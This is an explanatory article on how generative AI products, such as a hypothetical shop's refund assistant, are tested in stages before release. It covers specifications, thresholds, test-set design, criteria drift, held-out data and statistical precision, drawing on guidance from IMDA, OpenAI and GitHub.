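# How Generative AI Products Are Tested in Stages Before Release

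## What is tested before a generative AI product is released, and in what order?

A generative AI product is software that uses a generative model to produce text, images or other content. Chatbots, search assistants and document summarisers are common examples. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, and many companies rent that model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Google. Before release, the makers put the product through an evaluation pipeline, an ordered set of tests and decisions meant to establish whether it does its job and whether it causes harm.

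The model is only one part of what developers test. For example, an invented online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. When a customer types a question, an input filter screens it for abuse and for sensitive details such as card numbers. A search step then fetches passages that seem relevant from the shop's policy documents. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or simply retrieval. The surrounding code adds the question and the passages to a system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions to answer only from the policy documents and to pass the customer to a member of staff if the documents do not cover the case. The model uses all of this to write an answer, an output filter checks it, and the customer reads it. The shop's policy allows 30 days for returning most goods and 14 days for electronics. The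 assistant explains these rules but does not pay out refunds.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, lists much the same parts as typical. A fault in any of them can make an answer wrong. The refund assistant could run on an excellent model and still mislead customers because someone left last year's policy in the document folder, or because the search step fetched the page on gift cards.

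### Why a model's benchmark score does not settle the matter

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, including law, medicine, history and physics. A high score is some evidence of general ability, but not that the refund assistant will apply the 14-day rule to a pair of headphones, since that depends on a private document and on whether the search step finds it.

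*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) supports this with tests of models inside working applications at the software company EPAM Systems. The same configuration change improved the classification of users' intentions by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third. The choice of model also mattered considerably. In an agent that handled office tasks, the average number of actions with a real effect ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 per run across models, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 across software frameworks. Some of these comparisons rest on small samples or single runs, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other companies. The more useful finding is that the same change helped one deployment and harmed another, because it means that a team cannot assume another team's result will apply to its own product.

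Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, report something similar for scaffolds, the prompts and code that developers wrap around a model. They compared three leading models under four scaffolds, in 180 transcripts. One scaffold, meant to help users verify answers, raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. This is a position paper with a modest experiment, but the result is directly relevant to developers who add a safeguard that worked elsewhere and assume it will work in their own product, which is a common shortcut.

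Practitioners seem to have reached the same view through experience. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build LLM products in sectors from healthcare to law enforcement. Several used public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a comprehensive benchmark suite to evaluate the finished product. One described such suites as "bordering on useless" for that purpose. The sample is small and the interviews date from early 2025, but a general benchmark would not cover a particular shop's returns policy even with newer models.

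### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Software engineers usually test a program before release by giving it an input and checking that the output exactly matches the expected one. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives four reasons this method fails for LLM applications: outputs vary, many wordings are correct, requirements are often unstated, and models change.

A language model's answers to the same request can vary more than one might expect. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally with some randomness. Developers can turn the randomness down by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000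 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The main cause was the varying load on the server. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because each addition involves rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two tokens is chosen. The engineers removed the effect by rewriting the low-level calculations, after which all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. A shop that rents its model can't access those calculations, so it has to accept the variation.

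Both birthplaces are correct, which illustrates Commey's point about wording. A test that accepted only "Queens, New York" would fail eight good answers. Similarly, the refund assistant can tell a customer "you have 14 days" or "electronics must come back within two weeks", and the test has to accept either answer but reject "you have 40 days".

Unstated requirements cause a different problem, because testers do not know what to check. Everyone at the shop agrees that the assistant should be helpful, but nobody may have decided whether a helpful answer must mention the exception for opened software or ask when the customer bought the item.

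A model supplier's timetable can force a developer to retest a product even when the developer has changed nothing. OpenAI is scheduled to stop offering GPT-5 through its programming interface on 11 December 2026. It gave notice on 11 June and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, partly so that customers can test the replacement, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. A supplier can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

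The older testing methods are still useful. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into three layers: a shell of conventional code, an orchestration layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. Conventional tests work as well as ever on the shell. For example, an engineer can use one to check that the refund assistant's code retries after a lost connection. The orchestration layer needs both conventional checks and judgements about meaning, and the model needs methods that allow for chance. IMDA likewise presents its safety tests as an addition to standard software testing.

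### The stages in order

The work divides into eight stages:

1. **Specification.** Starting from the product's purpose and the harm that errors could do, the team writes down what the product must and must not do, in terms that someone can test, and sets thresholds, the scores it must reach.
2. **Test set.** The team turns the specification into a stored collection of inputs, each with a reference answer or criteria for grading.
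3. **Prompt design.** Using those inputs to compare versions, developers write and revise the system prompt until they have a build, one fixed version of the whole product, to put forward.
4. **Scoring.** A scorer, which may be a rule in code, a person or another language model, grades the build's outputs and so produces scores and a list of failures.
5. **Hallucination tests.** Testers compare the claims in the outputs with the documents supplied and report how often the product states something false or unsupported.
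6. **Safety tests.** Testers try to draw out harmful content, private data and breaches of the product's rules, partly by red teaming (probing it interactively, as an attacker or a careless user might), and pass on a record of what succeeded.
7. **Bias tests.** Testers take groups of people whom the product might treat differently, compare the outputs each group receives, and report the gaps.
8. **Release decision.** Those responsible set all these results against the thresholds and release the build, hold it or reject it.

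In principle, a team writes a specification, draws criteria from it, and then grades answers against those criteria, because each step depends on the one before. In practice, the order is much less tidy. OpenAI's guide for business leaders, *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), calls the process "iterative and messy" and recommends reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version to learn how the system fails. A team that follows this advice has a working prompt before it has a full specification. One engineer interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues held nearly the opposite view, that evaluation tools should exist before anyone starts on the product's functions. Twelve of the 19 interviewees began with informal "vibe checks", trying the system out and forming an impression, and most of those who had tried to make such checks into a repeatable process had not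 got as far as they wanted.

The eight stages are therefore tasks that somebody has to do, and teams repeat and overlap them. For example, if a red teamer gets the refund assistant to promise a refund after 60 days, the team has a new test case, a reason to revise the prompt and possibly a gap to fix in the specification. Commey recommends a loop of defining, testing, diagnosing and fixing, and rerunning the tests after every change to the prompt or model.

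No published standard fixes the number of stages. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a technical specification, ISO (2025), for applying its existing software-testing standards to AI systems, in which the choice of tests depends on the risks. Its companion document on assessing the quality of generative systems that take a text prompt and return text is still a draft.

### How published schemes divide the work

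Under IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide from January 2026, developers first identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, then test for those risks, and finally assess whether the results meet the thresholds. The guide covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA drew on a pilot with more than 30 companies. It does not set a single passing mark for all products, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry desk.

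OpenAI's November 2025 primer also has three steps, but it divides the work differently: specify, measure and improve. Specifying includes writing a "golden set" of example inputs and the outputs experts would want. Measuring means running the system under realistic conditions, and improving means changing the prompt, the data or the tests in response to errors.

In August 2026, after a project on detecting leaked passwords and keys, engineers at the code-hosting company GitHub published a seven-step testing cycle in *How to evaluate LLMs before production*. They start with the product decision that the tests must inform, collect a representative dataset, and run an offline evaluation, which uses stored cases before release. They then analyse the errors, make one targeted change, and check for regressions, things that worked in an earlier build but fail in the new one. The last step is an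 online experiment on real use.

| Function | IMDA | OpenAI's primer | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Identify | Specify | Product decision |
| Test set | Test | Specify | Representative dataset |
| Prompt design | Largely complete before testing starts | Improve | Targeted change |
| Scoring | Test | Measure | Offline and regression evaluation |
| Hallucination, safety and bias tests | Test, risk by risk | No separate step | No separate step |
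| Release decision | Assess | No separate step; measurement informs it | Before the online experiment |

Much of the difference comes from the intended reader. IMDA writes partly for compliance staff and outside testers, who first see a product after its developers have built it, so it emphasizes risks and says almost nothing about writing prompts. GitHub's engineers were improving one system, and they devote three of their seven steps to finding an error, making a change and checking what the change broke. A team that copied only OpenAI's three headings could easily forget to test for bias.

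Other guides divide the work differently. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, has five steps, one of which is choosing metrics. *About this playbook*, which introduces a guide for AI tools in low- and middle-income countries, sorts evaluation by whether it examines the model, the product, the user or the social impact. Its "model evaluation" checks whether the AI system performs as intended, and its "product evaluation" checks whether people keep using the product. Two teams that both report a product evaluation can therefore have tested quite different things.

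### Testing the whole and testing the parts

Within any of these schemes, testers can examine the product from outside, which IMDA calls output testing, or from inside, which it calls component testing. In output testing, the tester treats the whole product as a black box, sends in a question as a customer would and judges only the answer. This is the closest a test comes to what users will experience.

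Its weakness is that a correct answer can hide a fault. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant how long she has to return a coat, and the search step fetches the page on gift cards instead of the one on returns. The model answers "30 days" anyway because many shops in its training data allow that long. This shop happens to allow 30 days too, so the answer passes the output test. If the shop later shortens the period to 21 days (another invented figure) and updates its documents, the assistant may keep telling customers 30.

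Component testing can catch this, and IMDA describes two methods. A tester can examine one part in isolation, here by giving the search step a list of questions and checking which pages it returns. Or the tester can run the whole product with and without that part and compare the results. Commey suggests the second method for answers that are correct but unsupported, because if the answers are identical with retrieval switched off, the model may be ignoring the documents. The comparison is only a clue, since a model may give the same answer from memory that it would have given from the right page.

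Component tests can also miss faults, because they don't check how the parts work together. Ma and colleagues describe a formatting error in the conventional code that causes the orchestration layer to build a faulty prompt, so a model that works correctly gives a bad answer. Commey therefore recommends both kinds of test, output tests to judge overall quality and component tests to show where to focus repairs.

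Many teams do not run component tests. Van der Maden and colleagues use the term "results-actionability gap" for when a team has evidence of a failure but cannot tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model caused it. IMDA advises testing components even when the outputs look satisfactory, especially where errors would have serious consequences.

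## How is "good enough" defined before testing begins?

A test can reveal a failure only if someone has decided what counts as one. Developers define this in the specification, which they need whether they test the whole product or a single component. "Accurate and helpful" is a reasonable aim for the refund assistant, but two testers could disagree about whether the same answer passes.

### From an aim to a check

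A team should first identify the decision that the tests will inform, because otherwise it may have no way to tell whether a score is high enough. Suppose the shop is choosing between letting the assistant answer customers directly and having it draft replies that staff check before sending. A wrong return period does more harm in direct use, because nobody sees the error before the customer acts on it, so the shop should require a higher score for that use.

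The team then lists the mistakes that would do the most harm. IMDA suggests judging each risk by its severity and likelihood. Severity rises if the product faces the public, affects vulnerable people or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises if users can type anything, or if the product writes more than people can review. One of IMDA's cases is CREX, a startup whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills. CREX first set out how customers would use the platform, then used this to conclude that wrong emissions figures were its main risk. It also listed manipulation (someone prompting the system to report zero emissions) and leaks of clients' data.

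The shop's list of mistakes would include wrongly telling a customer that she has 30 days to return headphones, and refusing a return that the policy allows. It should also include handing too many questions to staff. Teams can easily forget this mistake, but if it isn't on the list, an assistant that handed every question to staff would pass every test because it would never give a wrong answer.

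The next step is to turn each aim into a property that a scorer can check. Fourteen of the 19 practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues did some version of this. One reviewed informal "vibe checks" and turned whatever had prompted each good or bad impression into a criterion. "Helpful" usually takes the most work because it can cover several largely unrelated behaviours. At the shop, it might mean asking for a missing purchase date, or referring a question to staff only when necessary.

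Finally, the team sets a threshold for each property. The refund assistant's specification might look like this if it is to answer customers directly (all figures are invented):

| Aim | Costly mistake | What the scorer checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Customer misses the deadline | The answer gives the right return period for the item | 97% of answers |
| Helpful | Customer gets a rule that does not apply | The assistant asks for the purchase date or type of item when the answer depends on it | 90% of such questions |
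| Cautious | Assistant invents a rule | The assistant passes questions that the documents do not cover to staff | 98% of such questions |
| Useful to staff | Assistant saves no work | The questions it passes on really needed a person | 80% of handovers |
| Private | Card details leak | No answer repeats a card number | No failures |
| Quick | Customer gives up | The answer arrives within five seconds | 95% of answers |

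Some of these requirements conflict. A more cautious assistant will invent fewer rules, but it will also send staff more questions that it could have answered itself. The team has to decide in advance how much of this unnecessary work it will accept.

### GitHub's secret-scanning project

GitHub faced the same kind of conflict, with higher stakes. Its secret scanning looks for passwords, keys and other credentials that developers have accidentally left in their code. Some harmless strings look like credentials, so the scanner raises false alarms that developers waste time investigating. GitHub's engineers wanted a language model to filter out the false alarms without hiding too many real credentials.

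Two standard measures describe the trade-off:

- **Precision** is the share of the flagged items that are real: real credentials flagged ÷ all items flagged.
- **Recall** is the share of the real items that the system flags: real credentials flagged ÷ all real credentials.

In a hypothetical batch of 300 alerts, 100 concern real credentials and 200 are false alarms. A filter removes 190 of the false alarms but also four of the real alerts. This cuts false alarms by 95% and raises precision from 33% (100 of 300) to 91% (96 of 106). Recall, counted only over the credentials in this batch, falls from 100% to 96%, and the four missed credentials may still give access to someone's systems. The reduction in false alarms means little without the recall figure, because a filter that suppressed every alert would also remove all the false alarms.

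The engineers therefore gave the measures different roles. The aim was to reduce false positives (false alarms), with precision as a related measure. Recall was a safety constraint. A version could go forward only if any fall in recall stayed within a preset range, because hiding a real credential can do more damage than an extra alert. Latency (response time), cost, reliability and compatibility with existing systems were operational guardrails. Among the versions that met all these limits, the engineers chose the one that removed the most false alarms. Averaging precision and recall would have allowed a large gain in one to hide a dangerous loss in the other.

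The quality of the measurements depended on the data. The engineers kept the code surrounding each suspicious string because the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation of the wrong value when a nearby one looked more like a password. They also found that a closed alert was poor evidence of a false alarm, since a developer might have closed it after replacing the credential or deciding to accept the risk. Counting all closed alerts as false alarms would have rewarded the filter for hiding some real credentials.

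The final version cut false positives by 95% on the offline dataset and kept recall within its limit. GitHub does not give the limit, the measured recall or the size of the dataset, so outsiders cannot tell how much recall was lost. The engineers say the result did not prove how the system would behave in every production scenario, but they treated it as enough evidence to begin an online experiment, which was the decision they had designed the tests to support.

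The refund assistant's handovers work the same way. In the table, the 98% for questions the documents do not cover is a recall threshold, and the 80% for handovers that needed a person is a precision threshold.

### Where thresholds come from

Justifying a threshold such as 97% is harder than setting one. IMDA's guidance starts with "hard gates", which are absolute limits for severe or irreversible harm. No failures are acceptable in a benchmark test for illegal content, such as terrorist or child sexual exploitation material, or for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. Developers fix whatever the test finds and rerun it until nothing fails. A pass means that they have dealt with the known cases, and IMDA accepts that the product may still produce such content in rare cases. Regulation can also impose a gate, such as 95% accuracy for a fraud-detection system.

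Where no absolute limit applies, IMDA suggests that a product taking over people's work should do it at least as well as they did. This seems the best standard for the refund assistant, since the shop could grade a sample of its staff's past replies against the same criteria. Grading them would take time and might show that the staff make more mistakes than anyone had assumed, but it would give the 97% figure some basis.

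A product should also be at least as safe as its previous version and the base model it runs on. The team can easily compare it with the previous version by running the same tests on both, although a poor first version sets a low standard. Comparing it with the base model can show whether further training or a badly written prompt has weakened the model's own safeguards. That comparison cannot show whether the product states return periods correctly, because the base model does not have the shop's policy.

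Teams can also compare their product with similar ones on the market, but most public leaderboards rank models rather than products. For a new kind of product with no reference point, IMDA allows a team to run a small sample of the tests and base the threshold on the results. This is probably the weakest basis, since the threshold then depends partly on the product's own performance. Some organisations instead start from a default threshold, such as the 95% safe responses used by Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies.

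Whatever the basis, IMDA wants teams to set thresholds before they test. This makes them think explicitly about which risks they will accept, and it prevents "moving goalposts" after they see the results. If no threshold has been set and the assistant scores 93% on return periods a week before launch, people who promised that date will find it easy to argue that 93% was always good enough.

A team may still change a threshold afterwards for a reason that concerns the risk. It should tighten the threshold if the tests reveal worse harm than expected. It can loosen the threshold if a later step will catch the errors, for instance if the shop decides that staff will check every answer before it goes out. The launch date would not be a good reason, because it doesn't reduce the harm from a wrong answer.

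### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot found

IMDA based much of this guidance on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it launched in February 2025 with its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI, including banks, a hospital and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how they chose their tests.

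Deployers prioritized inaccuracy most often, in at least 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case came next, with at least nine applications each. Choosing among the risks was difficult. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said that "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results" is harder than running the tests.

The foundation gives three reasons. Public lists of AI risks are long and keep changing, and even experts struggle to tell which risks apply to a given product. Many of the applications did work that nobody had automated before, so there were few precedents for a good or bad result. The outputs were also mostly free text, and "good" is much harder to define for free text than for a number or a category.

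Participants narrowed their lists of risks in two ways. The consultancy PwC and the bank Standard Chartered, testing a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, started with a comprehensive list and rated each risk by importance. Changi Airport and its testers started with what mattered to the airport and to the people affected by its public chatbot. The foundation found the airport's approach faster, but the bank's more reassuring where regulators take an interest. A small shop would probably do best to start with its own concerns, then check a standard list for risks it had missed, such as unfair treatment of customers who write in poor English.

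Even after choosing a risk, a team can pick a measure that does not capture it. Many testing tools include a "faithfulness" score, which compares an answer with the documents supplied. The foundation notes that this score may measure whether the documents support the answer, or only whether they contradict it. Suppose the refund assistant tells a customer that her money will arrive within five working days, but the policy doesn't include a timeframe. The answer passes only under the looser definition, so a team can't interpret the score without knowing which definition its tool uses.

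Weighting can cause a similar problem. A standard score for summaries may treat every fact in the source as equally important. But a summary of a colonoscopy report may be useless if it gets the number of polyps wrong, even if the rest is complete. The foundation therefore wants subject experts to approve both the definition of a measure and how it is implemented.

The pilot suggests that specification is difficult. It took up much of the available time, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases. The pilot can't show whether more careful specification led to better products, because the organisers did not ask to see the test results and 16 of the 17 applications were already live, some only for limited groups of users. IMDA and the foundation have continued the work since July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to the OECD.

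### Criteria drift

The approach described so far assumes that people can say what they want before seeing what the product does. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues argue in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people can do this only partly.

The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. A language model proposes criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners experienced in building LLM products tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt instructing GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet, excluding hashtags.

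The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another became unsure what the rule about hashtags meant after noticing that the model sometimes dropped the symbol and listed "Nike". This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

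Uncertainty about the criteria also affected participants' confidence in the checks. When asked whether the finished checks matched their own grades, participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria until they have judged some outputs. They doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, much as teachers revise a marking scheme when they see which errors their students make.

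The study leaves the size of the problem uncertain. Its nine volunteers had answered a call for people interested in this question, and most of them spent a single session on a task that was not their own. Someone who has run a returns desk for ten years would presumably start with firmer views about refunds than a volunteer has about tweets. The two forms of drift also deserve different responses. Testers who add a criterion after seeing a new kind of failure have learned something about the product, but relaxing "all" to "most" because the model keeps breaking the rule may be exactly what IMDA warns against.

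Later work has found the same pattern. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who use language models as scorers at work tried to correct a model's scores for tasks such as grading essays and screening job candidates. They found their criteria gradually as they read, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that grew out of a course Shankar helps to teach, advises against writing a detailed rubric (a set of grading criteria) before reading examples, because reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook whatever is not on it. In its example, a support agent passes refund requests to a person, as the policy requires, and only someone who reads the conversations would notice how frustrating customers find this. Shankar was involved in all three works, so they are not independent confirmations.

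In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other AI-generated ideas. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could be chance, so the study is stronger evidence that individuals are inconsistent than that their standards move in one direction. The relative importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. Refund answers are very different to judge, but if the same is true of them, a team can settle its priorities early and should expect more trouble applying those priorities to particular cases.

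### Revising criteria in recorded versions

Criteria drift is a good reason not to treat the first specification as final, but a team can revise its criteria and still keep its tests credible if it records each version. *AI Evals* recommends writing a rubric after the first review of outputs and updating it periodically. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for using language models as scorers, calls for such a record to include the concept being measured, the criteria that make it checkable, and the limits of those criteria.

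A team can also revise its criteria routinely. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person and a model judge label the same conversations independently. When they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and makes the final decision. A disagreement may mean that the person or the judge made a mistake, or that the criterion was unclear, and the team does not assume which it was. The team uses the results to update the specification, the reference labels and the judge.

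Recording a new version when grading criteria change does not make old scores comparable with new ones. *τ²-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, changed its grading criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that applying the new criteria to 800 older runs changed the verdict in 77 of them, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking. The benchmark's change log had listed the corrections, but without a warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable.

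Larger differences between models may survive a revision of the rubric. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored the same 270 conversations, from nine OpenAI models, under four successive versions of a rubric. The gap between the best and worst models stayed between 3.58 and 3.97 points. A small dip at GPT-4o varied more in proportion, from 0.13 to 0.30 points. A team that releases a build because it narrowly beat the last one therefore needs to know that both were scored under the same criteria.

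For the shop, this means doing most of the revising while the assistant is under development, and settling the criteria and thresholds before the final test. Suppose the first version of the specification did not require the assistant to ask for a purchase date, and the team adds that requirement after reading some early conversations. The old build scored 96% under the first version, and the new build scores 94% under the second (both figures are invented). The assistant could have got worse, or the test could have got harder. The team can find out by regrading the old build's stored answers under the second version.

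## Which test cases are needed, and how many?

Once the shop has settled its criteria, it needs test questions to apply them to. The team can find only the faults that those questions expose, and it can conclude less from a score based on fewer questions.

### Where test cases come from

Good test cases are hard to get. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, 13 of the 17 deployers named finding the right test data as a major challenge. Teams usually combine several sources because each omits some kinds of cases.

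Real questions are the best evidence of what customers ask and how they word it. A new product has no users yet, but the shop can start with old emails to its returns desk, after removing names and card numbers. Old records often need more preparation. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records for testing its report summariser, but they needed fresh annotation before anyone could use them in automated tests. Real questions are also mostly common ones, so a test set drawn only from them will contain few rare ones.

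The outcomes stored with real data can also mislead. GitHub's engineers found that closed alerts were not always false alarms. They recommend checking how each label came about and whether it fits what the test is meant to measure, then reviewing the important or ambiguous cases by hand. In the shop's records, a customer may have stopped writing because she got the right answer or because she gave up. If a member of staff once refunded headphones after 20 days as a favour, a team that used this outcome as the reference answer would mark a reply that correctly stated the 14-day rule as wrong.

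Experts can write cases that the records lack, with answers the team can trust, but their time is expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Experts also know the policy's vocabulary, so they may write tidier questions than customers do.

Test cases taken from past failures are useful for checking that old faults have not returned. However, they reflect the weaknesses of earlier builds and are usually harder than everyday use, so their pass rate is a poor estimate of how often customers will get a good answer.

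A language model can write synthetic cases quickly and in large numbers. In the pilot, the testing firm Verify AI used one to generate questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot. Another firm, Resaro, introduced errors into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant. Questions generated from a document may borrow its wording, which makes the answer easier to find. For example, "What is the return period for electronics?" is an easier search than "my ear things died, can i send them back". GitHub used synthetic cases to fill gaps, such as rare formats and missing context, but advises against using them in place of data that resembles production.

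Public benchmarks cost little and allow comparison with other products, but none contains the shop's policy. They are also subject to contamination, meaning that a model that saw the questions during training scores higher than it would on new ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data from model developers to prevent this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Testers in the pilot used benchmarks mostly for general risks such as toxic content.

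### Covering rare questions

If the shop drew its cases at random from old emails, it might get only a few about opened software. Teams therefore stratify the test set by dividing possible questions into groups and deciding how many cases each group needs. IMDA suggests varying the topic, the difficulty, how the question is asked and the kind of user, including malicious users.

A stratified set needs care when the team adds up the results. In this invented example, the shop tests 100 cases from each of three groups:

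| Type of question | Share of customers' questions | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | 70% | 99 of 100 |
| Electronics | 20% | 90 of 100 |
| Not covered by the documents | 10% | 84 of 100 |

The assistant passed 273 of 300 cases, or 91%. But hard questions make up a much larger share of the test set than of the questions customers ask. Weighting each group by its share of real questions gives 0.7 × 99 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 84, or about 96%, which is the better estimate of what customers will experience. The team also needs to report each group separately, because readers can't tell from either overall figure that the assistant mishandled 16% of the questions that the documents don't cover, where the specification allows only 2%.

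### Why developers should not see every case

Developers who keep revising a prompt against the same cases tend to overfit it, so that it works better on those cases than on customers' questions in general. Sometimes they add an instruction that fixes one test question and little else. Overfitting can also happen through luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 cases, and every version has a true pass rate of 92%. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will score about 97% on average. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the best version's score still tends to be too high.

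The remedy is to hold some cases back until the end. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, treats tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most serious common mistakes. The network suggests using two to five cases for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. The advice is for outside evaluators of models and builds on the draft practices announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The absolute number of cases matters more than the percentages. If the shop had 400 cases, this split would leave only 80 to 120 for the final test.

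Near-copies must stay on the same side of the split. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, describes initially getting this wrong with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school maths questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu had separated the templates, but some templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original question, so 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 original questions in one part also appeared in the other. Similarly, if the shop's developers tune the prompt on "Can I return headphones after 20 days?", the final test should not include a paraphrase of that question.

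Once developers have read the failures from a held-back test set and fixed them, those cases belong with the tuning data, and the team needs new ones for the next final test.

### Searching for failures automatically

People can only write test cases they think of, and trying every combination of a request's features soon becomes impractical. Eight features with five possible values each give more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days to run at five seconds per test. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for the combinations most likely to fail. The researchers, from BMW and two research institutions in Munich, tried it on assistants that find restaurants and other places for drivers, and on models that should refuse harmful requests.

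STELLAR represents each request as a list of features. For a navigation assistant, these include content (the type of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating), style (politeness, slang) and small disturbances, such as a missing word or a "hm". The search then works as follows:

1. The tool picks 20 combinations of features at random.
2. A language model turns each combination into a request, and the product answers it.
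3. A scorer rates each answer. For navigation, a model judge rates the wording, and code compares the venue with what the driver asked for.
4. The tool favours the combinations that led to the worst answers. It swaps features between them, for example giving one request the cuisine from another, and changes a few features at random.
5. It tests the new combinations and repeats the process until time runs out.

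The researchers gave STELLAR and the competing methods two hours for each model in the safety tests and three hours in the navigation tests, and averaged the results of six runs. The other methods were random search, a method that systematically combines features and, for safety only, the existing tool ASTRAL. STELLAR found up to 4.3 times more failures than these methods, and 2.5 times more on average. The researchers sorted the failures found in BMW's own system, across all methods, into nine types. A BMW testing expert said that earlier testing had not revealed two of them. In one, the assistant misread the name of a venue after a disturbed request, and in the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a technical filter. This is only one expert's view, but finding unfamiliar faults is a good reason to use such a tool.

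The number of failures is less reliable than the comparison suggests. Measured against people's ratings of navigation answers, the model judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.71 out of 1. Some of the reported failures were probably acceptable answers, so someone should check them before adding them to a test set. The search also cannot estimate how often customers will meet a failure, because it looks for difficult requests. With GPT-5-Chat, 24% of STELLAR's navigation tests failed, but this does not mean that drivers would get a bad answer 24% of the time.

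A search that rewards failure can also keep finding variations of the same fault. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) changed the tool to reward failures that differ from earlier ones. In over a million tests on five systems, the new version found fewer failures but more kinds. A shop deciding what to repair would probably prefer the new version, because 50 failures with one cause need only one repair.

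### How precise is a pass rate?

To estimate how often customers will get a good answer, the team needs cases that represent their questions, and it has to allow for chance. Suppose the assistant passes 368 of 400 independent cases, or 92%. Another 400 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

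Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.92 and n = 400, the standard error is 1.36 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 2.7 points, or 89.3% to 94.7%. If the team drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases, and an interval of plus or minus one point would take about 2,800 cases.

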